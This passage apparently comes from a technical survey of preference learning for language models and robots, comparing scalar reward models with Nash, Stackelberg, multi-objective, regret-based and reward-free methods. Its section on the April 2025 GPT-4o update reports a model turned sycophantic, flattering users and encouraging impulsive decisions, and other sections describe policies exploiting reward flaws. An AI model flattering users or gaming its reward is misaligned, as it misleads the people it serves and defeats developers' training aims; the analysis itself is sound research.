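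Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline in 60 per cent of comparisons. A version that played only against itself won 49 per cent, and one that played only against the fixed reference policy won 15 per cent. Munos and colleagues say the experiments do not aim to show that one approach is superior, since the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. They also did not measure how many cycles the preferences contained, so the 60 per cent cannot be attributed to the handling of cycles.

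### A leader and a follower

An equilibrium policy that chooses its answers at random is awkward for a product whose users expect consistency. Pásztor and colleagues avoid this by having the players move in turn, as in the Stackelberg games of economics. The Leader gives an answer, then the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer to it.

In the cycle, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The Leader expects this and chooses the answer that loses by the smallest margin. If C beats A 60 per cent of the time and the other two winning margins are larger, the Leader always answers A. Without drift penalties, there is always an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

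The Follower is also useful when a user asks for another attempt. Suppose the user's favourite is A and the cycle is symmetric. Two independent draws from the uniform Nash policy include A 56 per cent of the time, and three draws include it 70 per cent of the time. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower responds to each previous answer, the chance of including A is 67 per cent with two answers and 100 per cent with three, because each response is the next answer in the cycle.

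Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. To build a preference model, they fitted one reward model to each of the five attributes that humans rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated the five reward models as annotators with equal votes, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better. The Leader tied with Nash-MD and beat an RLHF baseline 61 per cent of the time. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59 per cent of the time and the Leader's answers 60.5 per cent of the time, but using it requires generating a second response.

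The RLHF baseline was a weak opponent. It maximised the average of the five rewards and collapsed to a single stock apology for not being able to discuss politics, which scored well on brevity and simplicity. This failure is serious, but it can be explained without a preference cycle.

A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to general prompts, the Follower won 45 per cent of comparisons, the Leader 35 per cent, and a DPO model from the same starting point 33 per cent. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, the DPO model scored highest at 75 per cent, followed by the Leader at 72 and the Follower at 62.

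### How often cycles occur

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, from the eighteenth century. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea to language models' own preferences, where pooling several consistent orderings produces cycles that look incoherent.

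For each prompt in HelpSteer2's validation set, Pásztor and colleagues took 20 responses, five from each of four models, and drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of every pair. They found at least one cycle in 57 per cent of these graphs. However, 20 responses contain 1,140 groups of three, and one cyclic group is enough to put a prompt in the 57 per cent. About 43 per cent of prompts had no cycle and another 33 per cent had between one and nine, so on roughly three prompts in four, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups of three were cyclic. Five reward models acted as the annotators, and their accuracy on held-out ratings ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, so some cycles may come from their errors.

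Other studies use language models as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent when the three systems being compared performed about equally well. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern. If human cycles are also concentrated among answers of similar quality, ignoring them does less harm than one would expect from their number. Judges can also create cycles by favouring whichever answer comes first, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied the order of answers in its tests.

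Some datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) searched UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated on several criteria, for triples where A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. The resulting test sets contain 216 to 363 items. They test whether a model can represent a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons, but they don't measure how often people's overall judgements are cyclic.

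### People who disagree

Pooling can hide a split among users even with only two answers, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60 per cent of users value a short answer at 1 and a detailed one at 0.9, while the other 40 per cent value them at 0 and 1. The detailed answer is worth 0.94 on average and the short one 0.6. If annotators come from the same population and never make mistakes, the short answer wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model then scores the short answer 0.41 higher, because the labels don't record that the majority only slightly prefers it.

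A preference model does no better here, because the pooled comparisons already lacked the information before anyone fitted a score to them. The model stores the same 60 per cent, and the Nash policy without a drift penalty always gives the short answer.

Annotators' mistakes can restore some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, because people make more mistakes when they care less. We can model each person's choices with their own Bradley–Terry model, multiplying their values by a sharpness $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 10$, the majority picks the short answer only 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so the detailed answer wins with 56 per cent of the pooled votes. At $\kappa = 20$, the majority makes fewer mistakes, and the short answer wins with 53 per cent.

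*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses populations of this kind. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method learns. For Nash learning the distortion is about $\kappa/2$, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee a better figure from such comparisons. For RLHF and DPO it is at least about $\kappa$ without a drift penalty. With the penalty it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$ or be unbounded, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Even the best method's distortion therefore grows as annotators become more decisive. These worst-case figures do not predict the loss on an ordinary dataset.

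In an argument about fairness to different groups, Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose pooled preferences form a cycle. They show that a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches the reward-maximising policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash policy still gives each answer about a third of the time. This sudden switch happens only without a drift penalty, because with one, a tiny gap between scores changes the RLHF policy only slightly.

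In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) keep the two-stage pipeline but change what the reward model outputs. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is absent from the data, including who the annotator was and which instructions they followed. They show that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses roughly by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, as it does for the short and detailed answers.

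Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a histogram. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. A response that wins about half its comparisons against both strong and weak opponents gets a wide distribution, which developers can read as a sign that something not recorded in the data is affecting the judgements.

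They trained such models on a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Ranking responses by a low quantile of their distributions, rather than by the mean, made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The policy could still train on a scalar, since a quantile is a single number, but the distribution gives developers more information for choosing which scalar to use. If the preference pairs are anonymous, neither a distribution nor a single score can show whether the group is divided or its individual members are hesitant.

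### Several criteria and one number

Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that no linear weighting would select some reasonable compromises. For example, three responses might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety $1 - w$, the third response always has a weighted score of 0.45, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the compromise.

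Other scalar rewards can avoid this limit of linear weighting. If each response's reward is the lower of its two criterion scores, the three responses get 0, 0 and 0.45, so a single number can still rank the compromise highest.

The difficulty returns if the developer cares about averages over many responses rather than each response. A policy that alternates between the two extremes averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than 0.45. This mixture is the best policy if the aim is to maximize the lower of the two averages. No scalar reward per response can make it the only optimal policy, because a mixture's expected reward is an average of its parts' rewards and can't exceed the higher of them.

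Another example is lexicographic order, in which safety always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. When both criteria vary continuously, no real-valued score can represent this order. When safety is simply pass or fail, a score can represent it by giving safety a large enough weight $W$ and letting helpfulness range from 0 to 1. But this works only when outcomes are certain. A fully helpful response that is unsafe with probability $p$ outscores a useless but certainly safe one whenever $p$ is below $1/W$, whereas someone with lexicographic preferences would choose the safe response whenever $p$ is above zero.

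### When a scalar reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over trajectories. A utility function whose expected value matches that preference exists if and only if four conditions hold, which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced for rational choice:

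- Completeness: for any two options, the goal favours one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Each of the difficult cases violates one of these conditions. A cycle violates transitivity. Lexicographic order violates continuity, since no gamble on safety is as good as certain safety. Maximising the lower of two averages violates independence. Under that goal, the compromise (0.45, 0.45) is better than (1, 0), but mixing each half-and-half with (0, 1) reverses the preference, because the compromise becomes (0.225, 0.725) and the alternative becomes (0.5, 0.5).

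With these four conditions a score for the whole trajectory exists, which is what reward models for text provide. For a reward on each step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two trajectories scales the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1. Utility then builds up step by step:

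$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the trajectory. The theorem is about which goals a reward can express. It does not establish that fitting a reward model to labels will produce the right reward. A developer may also decide that a goal that violates the conditions, such as following a cyclic majority, is not worth preserving.

### Leaving conflicts unordered

Completeness may be the condition developers are most willing to drop. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 is better than one that passes only test 1. A program that passes only test 3 is not obviously better or worse than either, but under any scalar reward it must rank above, below or equal to each of them.

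Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train only on the comparisons that the tests settle. One response dominates another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Their method, POLPO, takes DPO's implicit rewards and uses them to assign a probability to every complete ranking of a group of responses. Training raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with the known comparisons. For the three programs, three rankings put the first program above the second, and adding their probabilities gives

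$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

The score of the program that passes only test 3 cancels out, so the update leaves it alone.

POLPO was first tested on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program prints different words for multiples of two numbers, with sixty inputs as tests. It reached a 90 per cent chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples in every run. GRPO, with the fraction of tests passed as its reward, reached that level in only seven of fifteen runs, even with 512,000 samples. Partway through training with divisors 3 and 11, GRPO's programs passed 98 per cent of tests on average, even though they had only a 0.03 per cent chance of handling 33, the most important multiple of both, correctly.

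The gains were smaller on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The share of problems solved completely rose from 42.5 per cent with GRPO to 44.7 with POLPO for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 66.6 to 67.9 for a 4-billion one. In ablations on the smaller model, keeping POLPO's objective but ranking responses by pass rate gave 42.0 per cent, and keeping the dominance relation, which leaves conflicts unordered, but using GRPO's update gave 40.5. The gain seems to need both parts. POLPO also gets no signal from a group in which no response dominates another.

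### What normalisation erases

When developers do add several rewards together, GRPO's standardisation can discard information, and it is easy to blame the sum instead. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider groups of two responses scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. They argue that the second group deserves a stronger update because one of its responses satisfied both requirements. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71.

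The sum kept the difference between 1 and 2, but dividing by the standard deviation removed it. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the difference remains, with advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 in one group and −1 and 1 in the other.

GDPO standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so responses with totals of 0 and 2 get advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep their size stable. Summing erases which requirement a response met, and GDPO does not always recover this. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses, two of which satisfy only the first reward while the other satisfies only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues write that its advantages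 would be non-zero.

In their experiments GDPO usually did better. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Restoring the difference between totals of 1 and 2 was not the remedy, since the variant that did so never learned the format. A likely reason is that the format reward had little influence without any division, because it ran from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. GDPO puts the two rewards on the same scale, which amounts to choosing different weights.

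On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to give correct, short answers scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. But when Yamashita and colleagues used GDPO as a baseline on MBPP, their smaller model solved 36.5 per cent of problems, six percentage points below GRPO with the pass rate as reward.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights was a poor way to set priorities. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model broke the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. This rule puts correctness first, much as a lexicographic order would, but still produces a scalar reward.

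### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represents each response as a vector and compares two responses by their relative positions. In the simplest case each response is a point on a circle with angle $\theta$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\lambda \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)\big)$$

If A, B and C are at 240, 120 and 0 degrees, each is 120 degrees ahead of the answer it beats. With $\lambda = 0.8$, every win then has probability two in three, so the model reproduces the cycle exactly. Two dimensions are enough to represent a cycle, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) credits this ability to vectors of more than two dimensions. Larger models use $k$ such planes and add the results. The network processes each response only once, so comparing many responses takes little more compute than scoring them.

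Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, combine this model with GRPO. Their method, GPRL, has four steps:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt and compare every pair in each of three planes.
2. Average each response's results against the other seven, which gives it three scores.
3. Standardise each of the three scores separately within the group.
4. Add them and use the total as the advantage.

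A controller tracks each plane's share of the variation between responses. If one plane's share rises too far above its initial level, the controller lowers that plane's weight and increases the penalty for drift. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one aspect of quality, such as length, while making the others worse.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL won 56.51 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjusting for length. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same preference data, won 41.92 per cent. Umer and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the reward and call a scalar reward model "the wrong shape for the job". Their ablations allow a closer look:

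| Version | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a scalar Bradley–Terry model | 41.92% |
| GPRL with one plane | 44.21% |
| GPRL with three planes standardised together | 52.34% |
| GPRL without the controller | 52.84% |
| Full GPRL | 56.51% |

The most informative version standardises the planes together, using one mean and one standard deviation for all three scores. The planes have equal weights unless the controller changes them. The advantage is therefore the sum of the three scores, shifted and rescaled, so the policy trains on one summed score per response. This version keeps 10.4 of the 14.6 points that separate GPRL from the scalar baseline. Standardising each plane separately accounts for the other 4.2.

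So most of the gain did not require keeping the dimensions separate during the policy update. It came from some combination of a different preference model, scores that depend on the other responses in the group, and the controller, which added 3.7 points in the full version. Umer and colleagues did not run the Bradley–Terry baseline with a comparable controller. They also made the comparison at the third epoch, after the baseline had peaked, so stopping the baseline earlier would have narrowed the gap.

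The Bradley–Terry model sometimes did better than the General Preference Model. Umer and colleagues report results for two older methods, each with a small and a large preference model, and the Bradley–Terry model gave the higher length-controlled win rate in all four cases.

The GPRL paper also offers a proof that GPRL resists a policy that improves on one dimension and gets worse on the rest, provided the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. It contrasts this with a scalar reward that favours the exploiting policy because it ranks that policy higher. But the contrast assumes that the scalar is wrong, since a scalar equal to GPRL's weighted total would reject the exploit under the same condition.

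### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that training combines several reward signals, and that their choice and weighting shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

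This is a real case of one objective gaining at the expense of another inside a combined reward. It does not show that every scalar reward would have done as badly, since the earlier combination had behaved acceptably. OpenAI also presented this explanation as an early assessment and listed other changes that may have contributed, including fresher data and better use of memory, which had looked beneficial separately.

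Separate rewards might have made the shift easier to notice, but only if one of them had measured sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations and user trial looked good.

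## One score for many steps

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. In every recorded clip where the arm grasps the cup, it also lifts it, and annotators prefer these clips to ones where the arm misses. A reward model could give one point for the grasp alone, one point for the lift alone, or half a point for each. All three fit the labels equally well, but a policy trained on the first can collect the point over and over by grasping the cup and letting go.

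Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit for a result. Here, a few comparisons that include a clip of the arm grasping the cup and then dropping it would distinguish the three versions.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an ambiguity that remains however many equal-length segments annotators compare. In a task where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, adding two points to every step turns each −1 into +1. Segments of the same length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change, but the best policy changes from heading straight for the goal to never reaching it. Developers can avoid this problem by making every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total.

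A reward model can also credit an action for a lucky outcome. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that chooses between a safe action, which always leads to a neutral state, and a gamble, which leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent of the time. The safe action is better on average. In their dataset of four comparisons, the gamble beats the safe action twice and loses to it once, and the fourth comparison is between a lucky gamble and an unlucky one. A reward model fitted to these labels gave the gamble itself a higher reward than the safe action. Giving all the credit to the good state would have fitted the labels just as well.

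Their remedy makes a step's reward depend on what happened next. The reward model takes in the state, the action and a short vector that summarises the following steps, so a gamble that succeeded and one that failed can have different rewards. A second network, trained on a large set of unlabelled trajectories, learns which futures tend to follow each action. The method samples several of these futures for each step and averages their rewards. If the gamble is worth 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, and it succeeds 10% of the time, its average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is below the safe action's 0. The policy still trains on one number per step, but that number now reflects realistic frequencies for the outcomes rather than their frequencies in the few clips that annotators compared.

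### When a step's worth depends on the past

When preferences are non-Markovian, there may be no reward function that fits the labels, whereas in the cup example there were too many. Suppose annotators are comparing clips of the robot that has to take a parcel through a door. They prefer clips in which it picks up the parcel and then opens the door, and are indifferent between clips in which it does only one of these or neither. Let $p$ be the reward for picking up the parcel and $o$ the reward for opening the door. Doing neither scores 0, so indifference requires $p = 0$ and $o = 0$. But then doing both also scores 0, so the model can't represent the annotators' preference for clips in which the robot does both.

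A scalar reward works again if the state records whether the robot is carrying the parcel, or if the reward model processes the whole clip. But the policy needs the same information to act on the difference. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) points out that earlier work on control tasks ignored this by fitting rewards with memory, then passing them to algorithms that assume the reward depends only on the current state and action.

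Those earlier results nevertheless seemed to favour memory. The benchmark consists of eight sets of recorded robot behaviour with human preference labels, four for simulated walking and hopping robots and four for a robot arm. Every row below uses the same offline algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), to train the policy. Higher scores are better, and 100 is about expert level.

| Reward | One Hopper dataset | Average of all eight |
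|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, earlier implementation | 11.6 | 67.6 |
| Reward model with a recurrent memory (LSTM) | 57.9 | 69.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| Plain reward model, re-tuned by Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 | 83.7 |
| True reward | 83.1 | 81.5 |

The reward model in the fourth row also has no memory, but on average it did better than the Preference Transformer. Hejna and Sadigh tuned it more carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of the clips. Its scores on the Hopper dataset varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 35. Without this row, the table would suggest that a reward without memory makes the policy much worse. The comparison shows how easily a badly fitted reward model can be mistaken for a reward of the wrong kind. These tasks were not designed to need memory, so the table can't show that memory is useless elsewhere.

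### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

All the models so far assume that annotators prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think this describes people's preferences poorly. In the task where each step gives a reward of −1, a clip of the agent taking two steps towards the goal and a clip of it taking two steps away both total −2. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either clip, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

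They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

and the chance of preferring one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference in regret. The two steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away costs one point itself and another to undo, so the second clip has a regret of 4, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

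The two accounts differ most over luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $500, so buyers lose 50 cents on average. In one clip somebody buys a ticket and wins, and in another somebody walks past the shop. Under summed rewards, the winning clip scores 499 points higher, so the model predicts that annotators will always prefer it. Under regret, buying the ticket was a mistake worth 0.5 points whatever happened next, so the model predicts a mild preference for walking past, with annotators choosing that clip 62 per cent of the time.

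This gives regret a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret determine the set of optimal policies, even if annotators never make mistakes. Regret is never below zero, and only segments containing only optimal actions reach zero, so the segments that annotators rank highest reveal which actions are optimal. Comparisons made by summed reward can fail to determine the optimal policy, as in the earlier coin-toss example and in the task where a constant changes whether the agent should finish.

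To test which model fits people's preferences better, the researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, taught them a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid, and asked them to compare short clips. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54 per cent and 57 per cent for the participant's actual answer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

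With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving policies more often than the other model, but both models always did so with 180 or more.

Nothing in this game was random, so the experiment did not test the lottery case. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. The regret account also assumes that annotators can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by using a game in which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most positions. Regret fitted the answers better even though participants could not always recognise a good decision.

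### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, developers using most existing pipelines misinterpret their reward models. The negative of an action's regret is its optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which uses the best policy as the baseline. The reward and regret accounts both score a segment by summing over its steps, so the usual loss fits this advantage, which developers then use as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyze the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

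With an exact advantage, the mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy reaches it only by choosing an optimal action every time. Training can even become easier, because each action's advantage already includes its later consequences and they don't have to be learned separately. In tests on grid worlds, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward.

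Estimation errors can produce bad policies. If the fitted values of the best actions around a loop of four grid cells are 0.1 instead of 0, each lap adds 0.4 to the total, and a policy that maximises the total will circle forever rather than finish the task. If the fitted values are −0.1, every step lowers the total, so the policy ends the episode as soon as it can, even when it should keep going. Over 1,080 training runs, Knox and colleagues compared this misuse of fitted advantages as rewards with simply choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method did better. Including steps from after the end of an episode in the comparisons brings the best values closer to 0 but doesn't remove the bias.

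The same paper applies this to chatbots. A typical pipeline scores each reply in a conversation separately and trains the policy to maximise that score, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one turn, since a reply can please the user now and make the conversation worse later. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes the later effects, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. One number per reply can then be enough for a long conversation, provided that annotators consider how the reply will affect later turns. The training code would be the same under either interpretation, so the success of chatbots does not show which one is right.

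### Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization

Kang and colleagues designed Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO) to avoid the supposed bottleneck by training the policy without a reward model. The method has three parts.

The first is an encoder, a network that turns a recorded trajectory into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers, or 8 for one of the robots. The second is a policy that takes the current state and a vector $z$ as input. It is trained to reproduce the actions of the trajectory that the encoder turned into $z$. After enough training, the policy can imitate any recorded behaviour, including the bad ones, when given the right $z$.

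The preferences enter through the third part, a single learned vector $z^*$ that represents the behaviour annotators would like most. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of a preferred and a rejected trajectory, the loss is

$$\max\big(\|z^* - z^+\| - \|z^* - z^-\| + 1,\; 0\big)$$

Suppose $z^*$ is at a distance of 2 from the preferred trajectory and 2.4 from the rejected one. The loss is 0.6, and the next update moves $z^*$ towards the preferred trajectory and away from the rejected one. Once the rejected trajectory is at least 1 farther from $z^*$ than the preferred one, the pair has no further effect. The same loss also adjusts the encoder, so that it maps trajectories that annotators judge differently to different points. Training alternates between imitation and learning from preferences. The trained policy takes $z^*$ as its input at every step.

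OPPO uses vectors but still ranks trajectories by one number each, because its preference loss depends on a trajectory only through its distance from $z^*$. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it therefore cannot represent a cycle of preferences when the encoder is fixed. Unlike a reward, however, $z^*$ describes behaviour in a form that the policy can already turn into actions. A high reward shows that a trajectory was good but not how to produce another one.

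### How close a true scalar reward comes

The main experiment used three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with three datasets of recorded behaviour for each. A script produced 50,000 preference labels per dataset by comparing true rewards. The closest baseline is Decision Transformer, which has a similar policy network but takes a target total reward as input instead of a vector. Kang and colleagues trained it once with the true reward and once with a reward model fitted to preferences. The scores below are sums over three datasets, averaged over three random seeds. An expert scores 100 on each dataset.

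| Robot | OPPO | Decision Transformer, learned reward | Decision Transformer, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 283.2 | 241.4 | 275.4 |
| Walker | 261.7 | 271.2 | 269.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 172.8 | 170.4 | 169.4 |
| Total | 717.7 | 683.0 | 714.5 |

OPPO beats the learned reward by 34.7 points, more likely because of error in estimating the reward than because the reward is a scalar. The true reward is also a scalar, and it comes within 3.2 points of OPPO, or about 0.4 per dataset. If reducing the task to one number per step were the problem, it should have hurt the true reward's results too.

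The learned reward's overall deficit against the true reward comes entirely from Hopper. On Walker and HalfCheetah, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Two of the three Hopper results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 27 and 22. With three seeds, one bad run can account for much of a gap like this.

The baseline with a learned reward also had a disadvantage unrelated to the information bottleneck. Decision Transformer needs a target total reward when it acts, and Kang and colleagues gave it the same target whether it had trained on true or learned rewards. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of a learned reward, and its scale may differ from that of the true reward. A sensible target in true units may therefore be too high or too low in learned ones.

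This experiment also could not have revealed the bottleneck that Kang and colleagues had in mind. The labels came from a script that added up a scalar reward, and the final scores measured the same reward, so a scalar was sufficient by construction. A fair test of their argument would need annotators whose preferences depend on the order of events, and a reward model without access to that order.

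In one ablation, Kang and colleagues stopped the preference loss from adjusting the encoder but kept the vectors, the conditioned policy and the learned $z^*$. The total fell from 717.7 to 679.8, slightly below the Decision Transformer with a learned reward, so replacing a scalar with a 16-dimensional vector was not enough to produce the gain. Most of this drop, too, came from Hopper. Learning $z^*$ mattered far more. When they instead conditioned the full version's policy on the vector of the best recorded trajectory, the total fell to 581.9.

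OPPO's total score on Hopper also fell with fewer labels, from about 283 with 50,000 to 254 with 1,000 and 251 with 500. Kang and colleagues describe this as robust, but on one of the three datasets the score fell from 88.9 with 50,000 labels to 60.4 with 1,000. They did not compare OPPO with a reward model trained on the same reduced data.

OPPO's results are stronger with real human labels, on the eight datasets described earlier and again with three seeds. On the four walking and hopping datasets, OPPO totalled 382.2, against 334.9 for Preference Transformer with IQL and 337.5 for IQL with the true reward. On the four robot-arm datasets, the totals were 355.3, 298.7 and 314.3, in the same order. Judging by the scores in the two papers, Hejna and Sadigh's re-tuned reward model would close about a third of OPPO's lead over Preference Transformer in each group.

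OPPO's lead over training on the true reward is harder to explain by a loss of information. The true reward defines success on these tasks, so human comparisons can't contain more information about success. The difference must lie in how well each method turns its signal into a policy. OPPO imitates recorded behaviour with a transformer, while IQL estimates the value of each action. Kang and colleagues did not train their own kind of policy on a reward fitted to the human labels, which is the baseline needed to test the bottleneck on this data.

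### Two stages without a reward for each step

A method can also keep two stages without using step rewards. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) first train a predictor that estimates which of two segments an annotator would prefer. Its network computes a vector for each step and combines these vectors into a preference score for the segment, so it doesn't have to divide the credit between steps. They then use the predictor to label many more pairs from a large unlabelled dataset.

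In the second stage the policy learns to act more like the winners than the losers. Let $d(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones over a segment. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, training maximises

$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

If $\lambda$ were 1, only the difference between the two distances would matter, and the policy could drift away from both segments without penalty. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to staying near the preferred segment than to avoiding the other.

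An and colleagues tested their method, DPPO, with 100 to 500 human labels per task and five seeds. For the baseline, they used Preference Transformer and passed its learned reward to IQL. The table gives average scores.

| Task | DPPO | Learned reward with IQL | True reward with IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running (six datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen (two datasets) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
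| Robot arm in a kitchen (two datasets) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

DPPO beats the learned reward in all three groups, even though it also puts a separate model of human judgements between the labels and the policy. Having two stages is therefore not enough to explain why reward-based pipelines do worse.

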